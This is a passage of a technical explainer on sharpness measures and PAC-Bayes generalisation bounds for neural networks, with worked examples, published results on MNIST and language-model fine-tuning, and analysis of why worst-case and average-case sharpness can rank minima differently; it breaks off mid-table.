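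KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²),

where ‖w − w₀‖² is the squared distance between the trained weights and the reference point. The number of weights does not appear, so a network with many more weights than training examples can still have a useful bound.

In the quadratic approximation, the slope term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. The noise on different weights is independent, so only the diagonal entries of the Hessian contribute to the curvature term. This gives the result stated in the first section,

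expected sharpness ≈ ½σ² × trace.

A nonzero gradient at the end of training therefore matters much less here than for epsilon-sharpness at a small radius. The approximation applies to a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, but not directly to the error rate, which changes in jumps and has no useful second derivative.

More noise lowers the KL divergence but raises the training error. For a smooth loss between 0 and 1, write T for the trace and D for the distance ‖w − w₀‖, and ignore the small logarithm. The bound then exceeds the original training loss by about

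σ²T/2 + D/(2σ√m).

The best σ satisfies σ³ = D/(2T√m), and the excess is then 1.5 × (TD²/(4m))^(1/3). At this σ, the second term is twice the first. Under this approximation, doubling the trace and halving the squared distance leaves the bound unchanged.

### A worked example

The table uses an invented network with m = 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.01 and a squared distance of 100 from the reference point. The training errors are also invented. In practice, they come from adding noise to the weights and measuring the error.

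| σ | KL divergence | Square-root term | Noisy training error | Bound, square-root version | Bound, tighter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.447 | 0.02 | 0.467 | 0.387 |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 0.224 | 0.10 | 0.324 | 0.283 |
| 0.20 | 1,250 | 0.112 | 0.45 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

Doubling σ divides the KL divergence by four and so roughly halves the square-root term. Increasing σ from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the training error by 0.08 but lowers the square-root term by 0.223, so the bound improves. Increasing it to 0.20 makes the training error so high that the bound gets worse.

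The term ln(m/δ) is only 15.4, far smaller than the distance term. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million adds 9.2 to a numerator of about 5,000, so higher confidence barely loosens the bound.

The noise in such a bound is large. If the network has a million weights, a noise vector with σ = 0.10 has a length of about 100, while the trained weights are only 10 away from the reference point. A network can tolerate this only if the loss is nearly flat in almost every direction. The quadratic approximation may well fail over such distances, so a valid bound should use the noisy error measured directly, and the trace formula should only help interpret the result.

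### Searching over the noise level

In the equal-variance setup, σ is also the width of the prior, so choosing it after training breaks the rule that the prior must not depend on the data. A union bound allows the choice if σ comes from a list of K values fixed before seeing the data. Each value gets a failure probability of δ/K, so the chance that any of the K bounds fails is at most δ, and ln(m/δ) increases to ln(Km/δ).

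Jiang and colleagues searched fewer than 20,000 predefined values, which adds at most ln(20,000), or 9.9. In the worked example, this raises the square-root term at σ = 0.10 from 0.2240 to 0.2242. They took the largest σ at which the noisy training error was no more than 10%, using the same kind of bisection as for epsilon-sharpness. This gives all networks about the same noisy training error, so the ranking depends on the distance divided by σ. It does not minimise the bound, which requires computing the whole right-hand side for each σ. (Some of the later formulas in their appendix have σ instead of δ inside the logarithm, so it is safer to work from the theorem.)

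The noisy training error is estimated from a finite number of random draws, so a valid bound must allow for sampling error. With n draws and an additional failure probability δ′, Hoeffding's inequality adds √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)). For δ′ = 0.01, this term is 0.048 with 1,000 draws and 0.015 with 10,000. To save computation, one can choose σ using rough estimates, then estimate the error carefully with fresh noise only at the chosen value.

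### The reference point

The usual reference points are the origin and the random initial weights. Both are valid because neither depends on the training data, but they can give very different distances for the same network.

Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the initial weights, so the distance term in the KL divergence depends only on how far the weights moved during training. Their smallest single-layer network has 471,000 weights, which they drew with a standard deviation of 0.04 and cut off at two standard deviations, giving an initial weight vector with a squared length of about 580. If the prior were centred on the origin with a variance of e⁻⁶, their starting value, the KL divergence would be over 100,000 even if training had not moved the weights. With 55,000 training examples, this would make the bound vacuous.

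### One noise level or one per weight

Some weights tolerate more noise than others, so setting the noise level separately for each weight can lower the training error for the same total amount of noise. But if a weight's noise has r times the variance of the prior, the KL divergence rises by ½(r − 1 − ln r), even if the weight has not moved. For r = ¼ the increase is about 0.318 per weight, so a million such weights would add about 318,000, enough to make a bound from 50,000 examples vacuous. For the bound to be non-vacuous, the noise variance can therefore differ substantially from the prior's in only a small share of the weights.

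Neyshabur and colleagues suggest noise that grows with the size of the weight, σᵢ = α|wᵢ| + β, and a KL term equal to the sum of wᵢ²/(2σᵢ²). This KL term assumes that the prior has the same widths as the posterior, which depend on the trained weights. The result can be used to rank networks, but it is not a valid bound unless the prior's widths are chosen without using the trained weights.

Dziugaite and Roy describe an older method by Langford and Caruana that measures how far each weight can move on its own before the training error rises noticeably. In large networks, most single weights have almost no effect on the error, so testing them one at a time cannot show which ones matter in combination. Dziugaite and Roy instead optimised all the noise levels together.

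### Optimising the bound on MNIST

Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class task, digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks on 55,000 images until they had almost no training error. They then treated the bound as a loss to minimise:

1. Start with the trained weights as the centre of the posterior, and set each weight's noise variance to the absolute value of the weight.
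2. At every update, draw fresh noise and compute a smooth substitute for the error, together with the square-root term.
3. Follow the gradient to change the centre, all the noise variances and the single variance of the prior.
4. After 200,000 updates, round the prior variance to a value on a grid fixed in advance, and compute the tighter version of the bound with 150,000 noise draws.

The grid is infinite, so they assigned ever smaller failure probabilities to values further along it. At their starting variance, this adds about 12 to the numerator, barely more than Jiang and colleagues' finite list does.

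| | One layer of 600 units | Two layers of 1,200 units | One layer of 600 units, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 471,000 | 2,384,000 | 472,000 |
| Test error of the original network | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.508 |
| Training error of the noisy network | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.112 |
| Test error of the noisy network | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence | 5,144 | 8,558 | 201,131 |
| Bound | 0.161 | 0.223 | 1.352 (vacuous) |

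For the six networks trained on correct labels, the bounds ranged from 0.161 to 0.223, each holding with probability 0.965. To Dziugaite and Roy's knowledge, these were the first explicit non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than training examples. Much of the improvement came from details such as the form of the bound. With the same posterior, the square-root version would have given about 0.245 instead of 0.161 for the smaller network in the table.

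A KL divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or 0.016 bits per weight. Most weights must therefore have kept almost the same noise as in the prior, yet the network misclassified only 2.8% of its training images. This is good evidence that the trained weights lay in a large region of low error. With random labels, the KL divergence was about forty times as large, so the bound correctly distinguished learning from memorisation.

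The bounds were still five to seven times the noisy networks' test errors. They also apply to an optimised posterior rather than to fixed noise around the trained weights. The difference is small for correct labels, since the original weights stayed well within the range of the noise, but with random labels the posterior's centre moved considerably.

### Priors that use data

The KL divergence is small only if the prior gives reasonable probability to weights near the trained ones. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025), drawing on work by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, argues more generally that strong guarantees need priors that give enough probability to predictors that perform well. An initial random network performs no better than guessing, so a prior centred there is at a disadvantage.

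One remedy is to split the training set, train on one part to find a good reference point, and compute the bound on the other. The prior is then independent of the examples used in the bound, as the theorem requires. In the worked example, suppose half of the 50,000 examples are used to find the reference point, and the final weights have a squared distance of 5 from it instead of 100. At σ = 0.10, the KL divergence falls from 5,000 to 250, and the square-root term falls from 0.224 to 0.073 even though m is now only 25,000. The final training can still use all the data, but the training error in the bound must be computed on the second half alone.

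A PAC-Bayes bound is weaker evidence about flatness when its prior is learned from the first half of the data. In the extreme case where the posterior equals the prior, the KL divergence is zero whatever the curvature, and the second half of the data works like an ordinary test set. A low bound may therefore mainly show that the first half was enough to learn from.

Informative priors can also tighten PAC-Bayes bounds for objects other than weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies the optimisation of text prompts for language models. There are so many possible prompts that an uninformative prior can make the bound vacuous, especially with few examples.

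### The tightest bounds of 2025 and 2026

Bounds based on weight noise have improved, but mostly on small image networks. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, looked for the equivalent setting with the smallest KL divergence. For fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network with 86% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, this typically cut the KL divergence to about a quarter and the bound to about half, and it made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

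The tightest bounds for language models use compression instead of random noise. The prior gives more probability to models with shorter descriptions, and the posterior is a single model. If the description takes b bits, the KL divergence is about b × 0.693, plus a small term for encoding the length. Describing billions of weights would take far too many bits, so researchers start from a fixed pretrained model and describe only the change, which has to be tiny.

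Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that decide whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Their most compact method can train as few as one number per layer, round each to two bits and store a single 16-bit scale for all of them. This takes 80 bits for a model with 32 layers. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 training examples, the best bound on the error was 0.169, against a test error of 0.162. On the smallest dataset, with 792 examples, the bounds ranged from 0.360 to 0.395, against test errors of 0.143 to 0.204.

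Standard LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the frozen model, needed between 0.8 million and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and its bounds were vacuous on all four datasets. Yet its test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower than that of the compact method, which had the better guarantee.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained bounds for a four-billion-parameter model trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first trained a "teacher" with ordinary LoRA, then trained a much more compressible "student" to imitate it, and rounded the student's trained parameters to five levels. The compression bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not affect it. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage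 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. This bound averages over the randomness in the model's text generation and adds no noise to the weights.

Flatness still matters a little in these results, because coarse rounding shifts the weights and is useful only if the shift raises the loss very little. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments with the compact method, rounding to four bits raised the average loss on the training sample by only 0.004, and rounding to two bits raised it by 0.065. Two bits gave better bounds on the small datasets, where a short description matters most, and four bits gave better bounds on the large ones. Choosing the number of bits involves the same trade-off as choosing σ, but it affects only a few trained numbers, and most of the tightness comes from having so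 few.

The bounds also depend on the pretrained model, which serves as a very informative prior. This prior must be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. That is hard to check when developers do not publish their training data, since the data might include a public dataset such as BeaverTails.

If the only goal is a guarantee for one model, held-out data often gives a tighter bound. If a model's error on n held-out examples is e, its true error is at most e + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ. With the δ of 0.05 that Lamb and colleagues used, holding out 30,000 BeaverTails examples adds 0.007 to the measured error. A standard LoRA model with an error of 0.141 would then have a bound of 0.148, below the best compression bound of 0.169. On the smallest dataset, holding out 160 examples adds 0.097. LoRA's best test error there is 0.087, so the bound would be about 0.18,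 half the best compression bound, provided that training on fewer examples did not raise the error much. Lamb and colleagues argue for PAC-Bayes because, unlike a held-out bound, it uses all the labelled data for training and shows how the guarantee depends on the complexity of what the model learned.

### The noisy network and the trained one

A weight-noise bound limits the average error of networks drawn from the posterior, not the error of the trained network at its centre. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the original networks did better than the noisy ones, but the theorem does not guarantee this. If the average true error is at most 0.161, at most half of the noisy networks can have an error above 0.322. This still does not limit the error of the central network, which has probability zero under the Gaussian. Dziugaite and Roy note that going back from the noisy network to a deterministic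 one may require additional structure. Compression bounds avoid the problem because their posterior is a single network, but they cover only the compressed version.

A bound can be valid without ranking networks correctly. Across Dziugaite and Roy's six networks with correct labels, Kendall's tau between the bound and the original networks' generalisation gap is −0.47. The bound rises with network size, but the larger networks did slightly better. Tau between the bound and the noisy networks' test errors is −0.07. These errors differ by half a percentage point or less, so the negative values may be due to chance, but the bounds did not identify the best network.

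Neyshabur and colleagues doubted that the exact formula combines sharpness and KL divergence in the right proportions, so they plotted a curve for each network showing one against the other as the amount of noise varied. If one network's curve lies below another's throughout, that network is better by both criteria, whatever their relative weight. They tried this on networks that all fitted the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images perfectly but had also trained on different numbers of randomly labelled images. The networks that generalised worse needed a larger KL divergence for the same expected sharpness. On MNIST, the curves got lower as the number of hidden units grew to 128, matching the improvement in generalisation, but they did not explain why even larger networks did better.

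The reference point can matter as much for ranking networks as for the size of the bound. Across Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, Kendall's tau between the PAC-Bayes measure and the generalisation gap was 0.06 with the initial weights as the reference point and 0.29 with the origin. Dziugaite and Roy used the initial weights to get a non-vacuous bound, but the origin was better for ranking these networks.

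## Why the two measures can rank the same minima in opposite order

Epsilon-sharpness and PAC-Bayes bounds both perturb the trained weights, yet the flatter of two networks by epsilon-sharpness can have the higher PAC-Bayes bound. The rankings can reverse because epsilon-sharpness uses the worst perturbation while PAC-Bayes uses the average, or because the PAC-Bayes bound also penalizes distance from the prior. They can also reverse because the two measures use perturbations of different sizes, perturb different weights, or count different errors. In real networks several of these differences usually occur together, so it helps to examine them separately, starting with two hypothetical minima.

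### The worst direction and the average direction

Suppose two networks with 10,000 weights each reach minima A and B, both with zero training loss. A's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100 and 9,999 eigenvalues of 0.001, so its trace is about 110. B's Hessian has 10,000 eigenvalues of 1, so its trace is 10,000. The loss around A curves sharply in one direction and is almost flat in all the others, while the loss around B curves equally in every direction.

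In a ball of radius ε, the largest rise in loss is ½ε² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. With ε = 0.1, this is 0.5 for A and 0.005 for B. Gaussian noise raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the trace, which for σ = 0.01 is 0.0055 for A and 0.5 for B. So A is 100 times sharper than B by epsilon-sharpness, but B is about 91 times sharper than A by expected sharpness. The rankings differ because the worst-case perturbation of A lies entirely along its steep direction, while random noise has on average only one ten-thousandth of its squared length in that direction.

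The table shows how this affects a PAC-Bayes bound. For each minimum, σ is set so that the noise raises the average loss by 0.1. Both minima are at a squared distance of 1 from the reference point, so the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²). The calculation uses 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.01 and a loss between 0 and 1, and it omits the small term that choosing σ after training adds to the bound.

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
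|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 100 | 1 |
| Trace | 110 | 10,000 |
| σ that raises the average loss by 0.1 | 0.043 | 0.0045 |
| KL divergence | 275 | 25,000 |
| Square-root term | 0.054 | 0.500 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on the loss | 0.154 | 0.600 |

When the average rise is fixed, 1/σ² is proportional to the trace, so the KL divergences differ by the same factor of 91 as the traces. Minimum A is sharper by epsilon-sharpness but has a much tighter PAC-Bayes bound.

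The average rise in loss is the same for both minima, but the noisy networks around B are more reliable. For B, almost every draw of the noise raises the loss by between 0.097 and 0.103. For A, the rise depends almost entirely on one random number, the step along the steep direction, and about one draw in twenty raises the loss by more than 0.35. A PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average, so it does not reflect this difference in spread.

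Dividing the trace by the largest eigenvalue gives a rough count of the steep directions, which is 1.1 for A and 10,000 for B. The two measures disagree only if the network whose largest eigenvalue is smaller has enough additional steep directions to give it the larger trace. A's largest eigenvalue is 100 times B's, so B needs more than 100 times as many steep directions as A, and it has about 9,000 times as many.

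If the neighbourhood is a box instead of the ball used so far, the worst rise in loss also depends on how the steep direction lies relative to the individual weights. With half-width ε, B's worst rise is 5,000ε². If A's steep direction lies along a single weight, A's worst rise is only 55ε², so A is the flatter minimum, as it is by expected sharpness. But if the steep direction is spread evenly over all 10,000 weights, one corner of the box lies a distance of 100ε along it, and the loss there rises by 500,000ε², 100 times as much as for B. The order changes once the direction is spread over about 100 weights. Changing how the direction is spread doesn't affect the eigenvalues or the expected sharpness, so measurements in a box and in a ball can also disagree with each other.

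Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar reversal in trained diagonal linear networks. These very simple networks multiply each input by a coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are weights, and add up the results. With suitably standardised inputs, and disturbances scaled so that only the product uᵢvᵢ matters, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients and worst-case sharpness to the largest of them. The coefficients (1, 1, 1, 1) are therefore sharper on average than (3, 0, 0, 0), with a sum of 4 rather than 3, but flatter in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 rather than 3.

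The researchers trained 200 of these networks, with different learning rates and starting weights, on a task in which 90% of the 200 true coefficients were zero. Average-case and worst-case sharpness could rank the networks in opposite order. Average-case sharpness predicted test loss better on this task, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.8, because a small sum favours solutions with many zeros. If most of the true coefficients had been similar in size, the maximum would have been more suitable. So when the two measures disagree, the Hessian alone is not enough to determine which better predicts test loss.

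### The distance from the reference point

At a fixed average rise of 0.1, the KL divergence is the trace times the squared distance, divided by 0.4. If B stays at a squared distance of 1 and A moves to a squared distance of 91, about 9.5 times as far from the reference point as B, the two KL divergences are equal. If A moves any further, B has the better bound. At a squared distance of 200, A's KL divergence is 55,000 and its bound is 0.84, compared with 0.60 for B.

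Epsilon-sharpness does not depend on distance, so A remains 100 times sharper at any distance. Choosing σ to minimise the bound leaves the threshold at 91, because the excess then depends on the trace times the squared distance.

Once A is far enough from the reference point, both measures rank it last. Its epsilon-sharpness is high because the loss rises steeply in one direction, and its PAC-Bayes bound is high because of the distance. The measures can therefore agree by coincidence, and they may no longer agree if the reference point changes.

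The distance term also affected the ranking of Jiang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. The noise level alone, scored as 1/σ², had a Kendall's tau of 0.30 with the generalisation gap. Adding the squared distance from the origin barely changed this, but adding the distance from the initial weights reduced it to the 0.06 given in the previous section. The noise measurements were the same in all three cases, so the distance from the initial weights must have caused the drop.

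In a linear model, sharpness depends only on the size of the weights, so the two terms cannot vary independently. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that two networks with several layers can have weights of the same total size but very different sharpness, for example if neighbouring layers in one interact only weakly. They proved a bound on expected sharpness that holds if the layers do not largely cancel each other, small disturbances switch few hidden units on or off, and no unit has far larger incoming weights than the rest of its layer.

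In the doctoral thesis *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur (2017) checked these conditions on a ten-layer MNIST network and found that the trained weights were very similar to the random starting weights in this respect. The conditions may help explain why such networks tolerate noise, but they are unlikely to separate good trained networks from bad ones.

### How far the weights move

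A network can be flat close to its minimum and steep further out. Compare two losses with a single weight w, measured from the minimum:

- **Loss C:** 0.5w² + 1,000w⁴, with a curvature of 1 at the minimum
- **Loss D:** 5w², with a curvature of 10 everywhere

For a shift of 0.01, the loss rises by 0.00006 from minimum C and by 0.0005 from minimum D. For a shift of 0.1, it rises by 0.105 from C and by 0.05 from D. The two increases are equal at a shift of 0.067, so C is flatter than D below that radius and sharper above it. The largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace measure only the curvature at the minimum, and both rank C as flatter.

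Worst-case and average-case sharpness can disagree even when ε and σ are equal and there is only one direction to move in. With ε = 0.05, the worst rise in loss is 0.0075 for C and 0.0125 for D. With σ = 0.05, the average rise is 0.02 for C and 0.0125 for D. The average is higher for C because Gaussian noise sometimes goes well beyond σ, where the fourth power in C makes the loss rise steeply.

Fixing the allowed rise in loss instead of the radius does not solve the problem, because the choice of limit can also decide the order. With a limit of 0.001, C allows a shift of 0.028 and D only 0.014, but with a limit of 0.1, C allows 0.099 and D allows 0.141.

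In large networks, it is hard to say which measure tests points farther from the minimum. With ten million weights, noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 32 but typically moves the weights only about 0.01 along any one eigenvector of the Hessian. A worst-case search in a ball of radius 0.5 moves them at most 0.5 in total, but all of that can be along the steepest eigenvector. The quadratic approximation can therefore hold for one of these perturbations and fail for the other.

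At very small radii, a remaining gradient can also reverse the order. Suppose training stopped slightly early for B, leaving a gradient of length 0.1, while A is exactly at its minimum. In a ball of radius 0.001, the worst rise is 0.0001 for B and 0.00005 for A, so B is twice as sharp. In a ball of radius 0.1, the worst rise is 0.015 for B and 0.5 for A. Expected sharpness is about the same as before at both radii, because the gradient's effect averages to zero.

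### Which weights and which mistakes count

Some sharpness measures use the rise in loss when the weights are disturbed, and others use the rise in error rate. Take two networks that each classify 100 training examples into two classes, with almost no loss beforehand. After the disturbance, the first network gives the correct class a probability just under one half on 30 examples. Its error rate is 30%, but its average loss is only 0.21. The second network misclassifies five examples, but so confidently that each has a loss of 10. Its error rate is 5%, and its average loss is 0.5. The first network is therefore sharper by error rate and the second by loss. Multiplying all of a network's outputs by the same positive number can also change the loss without changing any classifications, a problem discussed in the next section.

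This difference affects Jiang and colleagues' worst-case search, which raises the cross-entropy before counting mistakes, but not their noise measurement, which counts mistakes directly. The point with the highest cross-entropy may not have the most mistakes, so even a search that maximises cross-entropy perfectly can miss a point with a higher error rate.

How far each weight is disturbed also matters. Suppose each eigenvector corresponds to one weight, A's steep direction is a weight of size 0.005, and all the other weights in both networks have size 0.1. If each weight is disturbed in proportion to its size, every eigenvalue is in effect multiplied by the square of its weight. A's largest value becomes 100 × 0.005² = 0.0025, and B's becomes 1 × 0.1² = 0.01. B is now four times as sharp as A even in the worst case, because A's steep weight hardly moves.

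Comparing networks of different sizes also requires choosing whether to keep the noise per weight or the total length of the noise the same. A network with a million weights and a curvature of 0.1 in every direction has a trace of 100,000, so with the same σ for every weight it is ten times as sharp as B. If the total length of the noise is the same instead, each weight in the larger network moves less, and the network is a tenth as sharp as B. Epsilon-sharpness in a ball also gives a factor of a tenth. A comparison of sharpness alone can use either convention, but the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the noise per weight. Extra weights with any curvature therefore raise the bound unless the squared distance falls enough to compensate.

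### From random noise to a worst-case bound

Despite these differences, an inequality connects the two measures. Gaussian noise on one weight exceeds tσ in either direction with probability at most 2e^(−t²/2). For n weights, the chance that the noise on any of them exceeds tσ is at most 2n·e^(−t²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the noise stays inside a box of half-width

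α = σ√(2 ln(2n/δ)).

For ten million weights and δ = 0.01, the half-width is about 6.5σ. It grows slowly with the number of weights, reaching 7.5σ for ten billion.

Inside the box, the training error is at most its highest value there. Outside, it is at most 1, and the noise falls outside with probability at most δ. The average training error of the noisy network is therefore at most the worst error in the box plus δ. Writing D for the distance from the reference point and replacing σ with α in the KL divergence gives

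true error ≤ worst training error in the box + δ + √[(D² ln(2n/δ)/α² + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))].

The true error here is still an average over noisy networks. Jiang and colleagues use a bound of this kind without the separate δ and add a penalty for searching over α.

This worst-case bound is never tighter than the average-case bound it comes from. Both use the same noise and the same KL divergence, but the worst-case bound replaces the average training error with a quantity that is at least as large. This is true for every σ, so it remains true when σ is chosen separately to minimize each bound.

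It is tempting to conclude that the two bounds must rank networks in roughly the same order. A and B show why they need not. With 10,000 weights and δ = 0.01, the half-width of the box is 5.4σ. If A's steep direction is spread evenly over all the weights, the rises in loss are:

| | Average rise | Worst rise in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum A | 55σ² | 14,500,000σ² |
| Minimum B | 5,000σ² | 145,000σ² |

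The worst rise is larger than the average rise for each minimum, as the inequality requires, but the two measures rank A and B in opposite order. The worst rise is about 264,000 times the average for A and 29 times the average for B. The inequality does not fix this ratio, so it can vary from one network to another. If A's steep direction were a single weight, the ratio would be 29 for both minima, and the two measures would rank them in the same order.

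If the worst rise in the box is limited to 0.1 and the squared distance is again 1, the KL divergence is about 73 million for A and 725,000 for B. With 50,000 training examples, the looseness also makes both worst-case bounds vacuous, whereas the average-case bounds were 0.154 and 0.600.

A loose bound can still rank networks better than a tighter one, because a good ranking only needs the factor between the bound and the true error to be similar across networks, even if that factor is large. With the origin as the reference point, Jiang and colleagues found a tau of 0.40 between the worst-case bound and the generalisation gap, compared with 0.29 for the average-case bound. Removing the distance term hardly changed either value, so the advantage seems to come from how the weights were disturbed.

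### True and random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues reported a disagreement between the two measures in real networks. They trained VGG, a standard convolutional image classifier, to zero training error on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. A network that has memorised random labels cannot predict new ones, so a useful measure should score it worse.

According to the paper, epsilon-sharpness correctly ranked networks trained on true labels as less sharp than those trained on random labels when the networks were bigger, but it reversed the order for smaller ones. However, the paper describes training one VGG network on subsets of different sizes, so "smaller" may refer to the amount of training data instead of the number of weights.

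Expected sharpness and the KL divergence together gave the correct order. The curves plotting one against the other, introduced in the previous section, were significantly lower for networks trained on true labels. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks trained on random labels had the larger KL divergence. Adding training examples also shifted the curves much more for random labels, which fits the idea that a network has to memorise each random label separately.

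The experiment does not show which difference between the measures was responsible, because several changed at once:

- **Direction and distance.** Epsilon-sharpness used the worst disturbance and no distance term, while the joint measure used average disturbances and the KL divergence.
- **Shape of the disturbance.** The box had a half-width of 0.0005(|w| + 1) for a weight w, and the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of α(10|w| + 1), where α sets the overall noise level. Compared with a weight of zero, a weight of size 1 could therefore move twice as far in the box, but had 11 times as much noise.
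- **Search.** The worst-case search took 2,000 steps of stochastic gradient ascent with a fixed step size, starting at the minimum itself. Training had continued until the cross-entropy was below 0.0001, so the gradient at the start was probably weak, and some of the epsilon-sharpness values may be too low.

The distance term may explain much of this result. The paper also tested four measures of weight size, each divided by a measure of how confidently the network classified its training examples. All four were higher for random labels, even though none involves perturbing the weights. The KL divergence here also measures weight size, but the unusual noise makes it less sensitive to large weights. Increasing a weight from 1 to 10 raises its contribution by only about 19%, whereas with equal noise on every weight the same increase would multiply the contribution by 100.

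Jiang and colleagues object that random labels change the dataset artificially, so conclusions from tests that use them may not carry over to ordinary training. Andriushchenko and colleagues' rule of comparing networks only on the same loss surface would also exclude such tests, since networks trained on true and random labels are minima of different functions.

Neyshabur and colleagues' test, described in the previous section, partly meets this objection. Each network was trained on the same 10,000 correctly labelled images plus a varying number of randomly labelled ones, so every network was a minimum of the loss on the same true labels. Epsilon-sharpness again did poorly, unlike the joint measure, but the size of the weights alone also tracked the test error. However, the networks differed because they were made to memorise different numbers of random labels. Memorising more labels probably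 made the weights larger, so the test favours any measure that includes weight size.

On MNIST, the joint measure failed for networks with more than 128 hidden units. Networks with 32 units already fit the training data, so a better fit does not explain the lower test errors of larger networks. Some measures of weight size also began to rise beyond 128 units. Part of the reason may be that expected sharpness and the KL divergence both sum contributions from every weight, so a wider network can score worse even if each weight is no more sensitive.

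Given this failure, the two CIFAR-10 tests show only that sharpness can rank minima in the wrong order when it leaves out weight size. They don't show that adding the KL divergence gives the right order in general.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

When epsilon-sharpness and a PAC-Bayes measure rank two networks differently, the following checks, done in order, should show why. Each removes one possible cause.

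1. **Repeat both measurements.** Use new noise draws and new random starts, and run the worst-case search for longer. If the order changes between repeats, the disagreement may be no more than measurement error.
2. **Make the disturbances and scores match.** Use the same training examples and the same loss for both measures, and disturb the weights either equally or in proportion to their size in both. For networks of different sizes, try both the same σ and the same total noise length. If the disagreement disappears, restore the original settings one at a time to find the one responsible.
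3. **Remove the distance term.** Compare epsilon-sharpness with expected sharpness alone. If these agree but the full PAC-Bayes measure does not, the distance is the cause. Switching between the origin and the initial weights will show how much the result depends on the reference point.
4. **Vary the radius and the noise level.** Plot the rise in loss for both networks over a wide range of each. If the curves cross, the order depends on the scale of the disturbance. If doubling a small radius only doubles the worst rise, the remaining slope is dominating, and the networks need more training or a larger radius.
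5. **Compare the largest eigenvalue with the trace.** Power iteration gives the largest eigenvalue. Where doubling σ quadruples the expected sharpness, the trace is approximately twice the expected sharpness divided by σ². If one network has the larger eigenvalue and the other the larger trace, the cause is the difference between the worst and average directions.

If the worst-case measure uses a box, the last step also requires the number of weights that share the steepest direction. This number is 1 divided by the sum of the fourth powers of the unit eigenvector's entries. It equals 1 if the direction involves only one weight and n if the direction is spread evenly over all n weights.

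In a large collection of networks, the best pairs to examine are those where the two measures disagree about which network is sharper, each by a wide margin. Sampling error is unlikely to explain such a disagreement, and these pairs should show its cause most clearly.

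## Removing the effect of weight and output scale

Many settings of the weights can make a network compute the same function, but the measures described so far usually give a different value for each setting. Two networks may therefore differ in sharpness only because training distributed scale differently among their layers. The size of a classifier's outputs causes a similar problem, since larger outputs can lower the measured sharpness without changing any classifications.

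### Identical networks with different sharpness

Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number *a* multiplies its output by *a*. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, multiplying every first-layer weight by *a* and dividing every second-layer weight by *a* therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. Dinh and colleagues used this rescaling symmetry to show that common sharpness measures cannot explain generalisation on their own.

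Rescaling divides the curvature along each first-layer weight by a² and multiplies the curvature along each second-layer weight by a². These curvatures are the diagonal entries of the Hessian. At a minimum with a non-zero Hessian, at least one diagonal entry is positive, and the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any of them. A large or small enough a can therefore raise both the largest eigenvalue and the trace above any chosen number.

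Counting steep directions has the same problem as measuring the steepest one. In a deeper network whose Hessian has rank r and whose smallest layer has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues above any limit. If the rank is 50,000 and the smallest layer has 5,000 weights, rescaling can make at least 45,000 directions steep.

Epsilon-sharpness in a ball also fails. If rescaling shrinks the first layer to a length of ε, the ball contains a point where all the first-layer weights are zero. At that point the network gives every image the same output, so with ten equally common classes its loss is at least 2.3. Dinh and colleagues could not show a similar problem for the random-subspace version of epsilon-sharpness in ReLU networks.

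For their result on volume, they follow Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in defining flatness as the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays within a fixed tolerance. In a ReLU network this volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero, so it can't distinguish between these minima. The proof starts with a small box around the minimum in which the loss stays within the tolerance. Rescaling moves the box to equivalent weights and multiplies its volume by a^(n₁ − n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If the layers differ in size, this factor has no upper limit. If they are the same size, the box's volume doesn't change, but infinitely many separate copies of the box fit along the curve of equivalent weights.

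### A loss with two weights

The smallest example is the loss

L(w₁, w₂) = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2.

A network with one hidden unit is trained to output 1 when its input is 1. Every pair of weights (a, 1/a) with a > 0 is a minimum of the loss, and all of these pairs give the same function. At (a, 1/a), the Hessian has diagonal entries 1/a² and a² and off-diagonal entries of 1. One eigenvalue is zero because the loss does not change along the curve of equivalent weights. The other is a² + 1/a², which is also the trace and the squared distance from the origin.

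The last column of the table gives the KL divergence of the usual Gaussian measure, with equal noise on both weights, the origin as the reference point, and σ set so that the second-order rise in loss is 0.1.

| a | Weights | Largest eigenvalue | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 10 |
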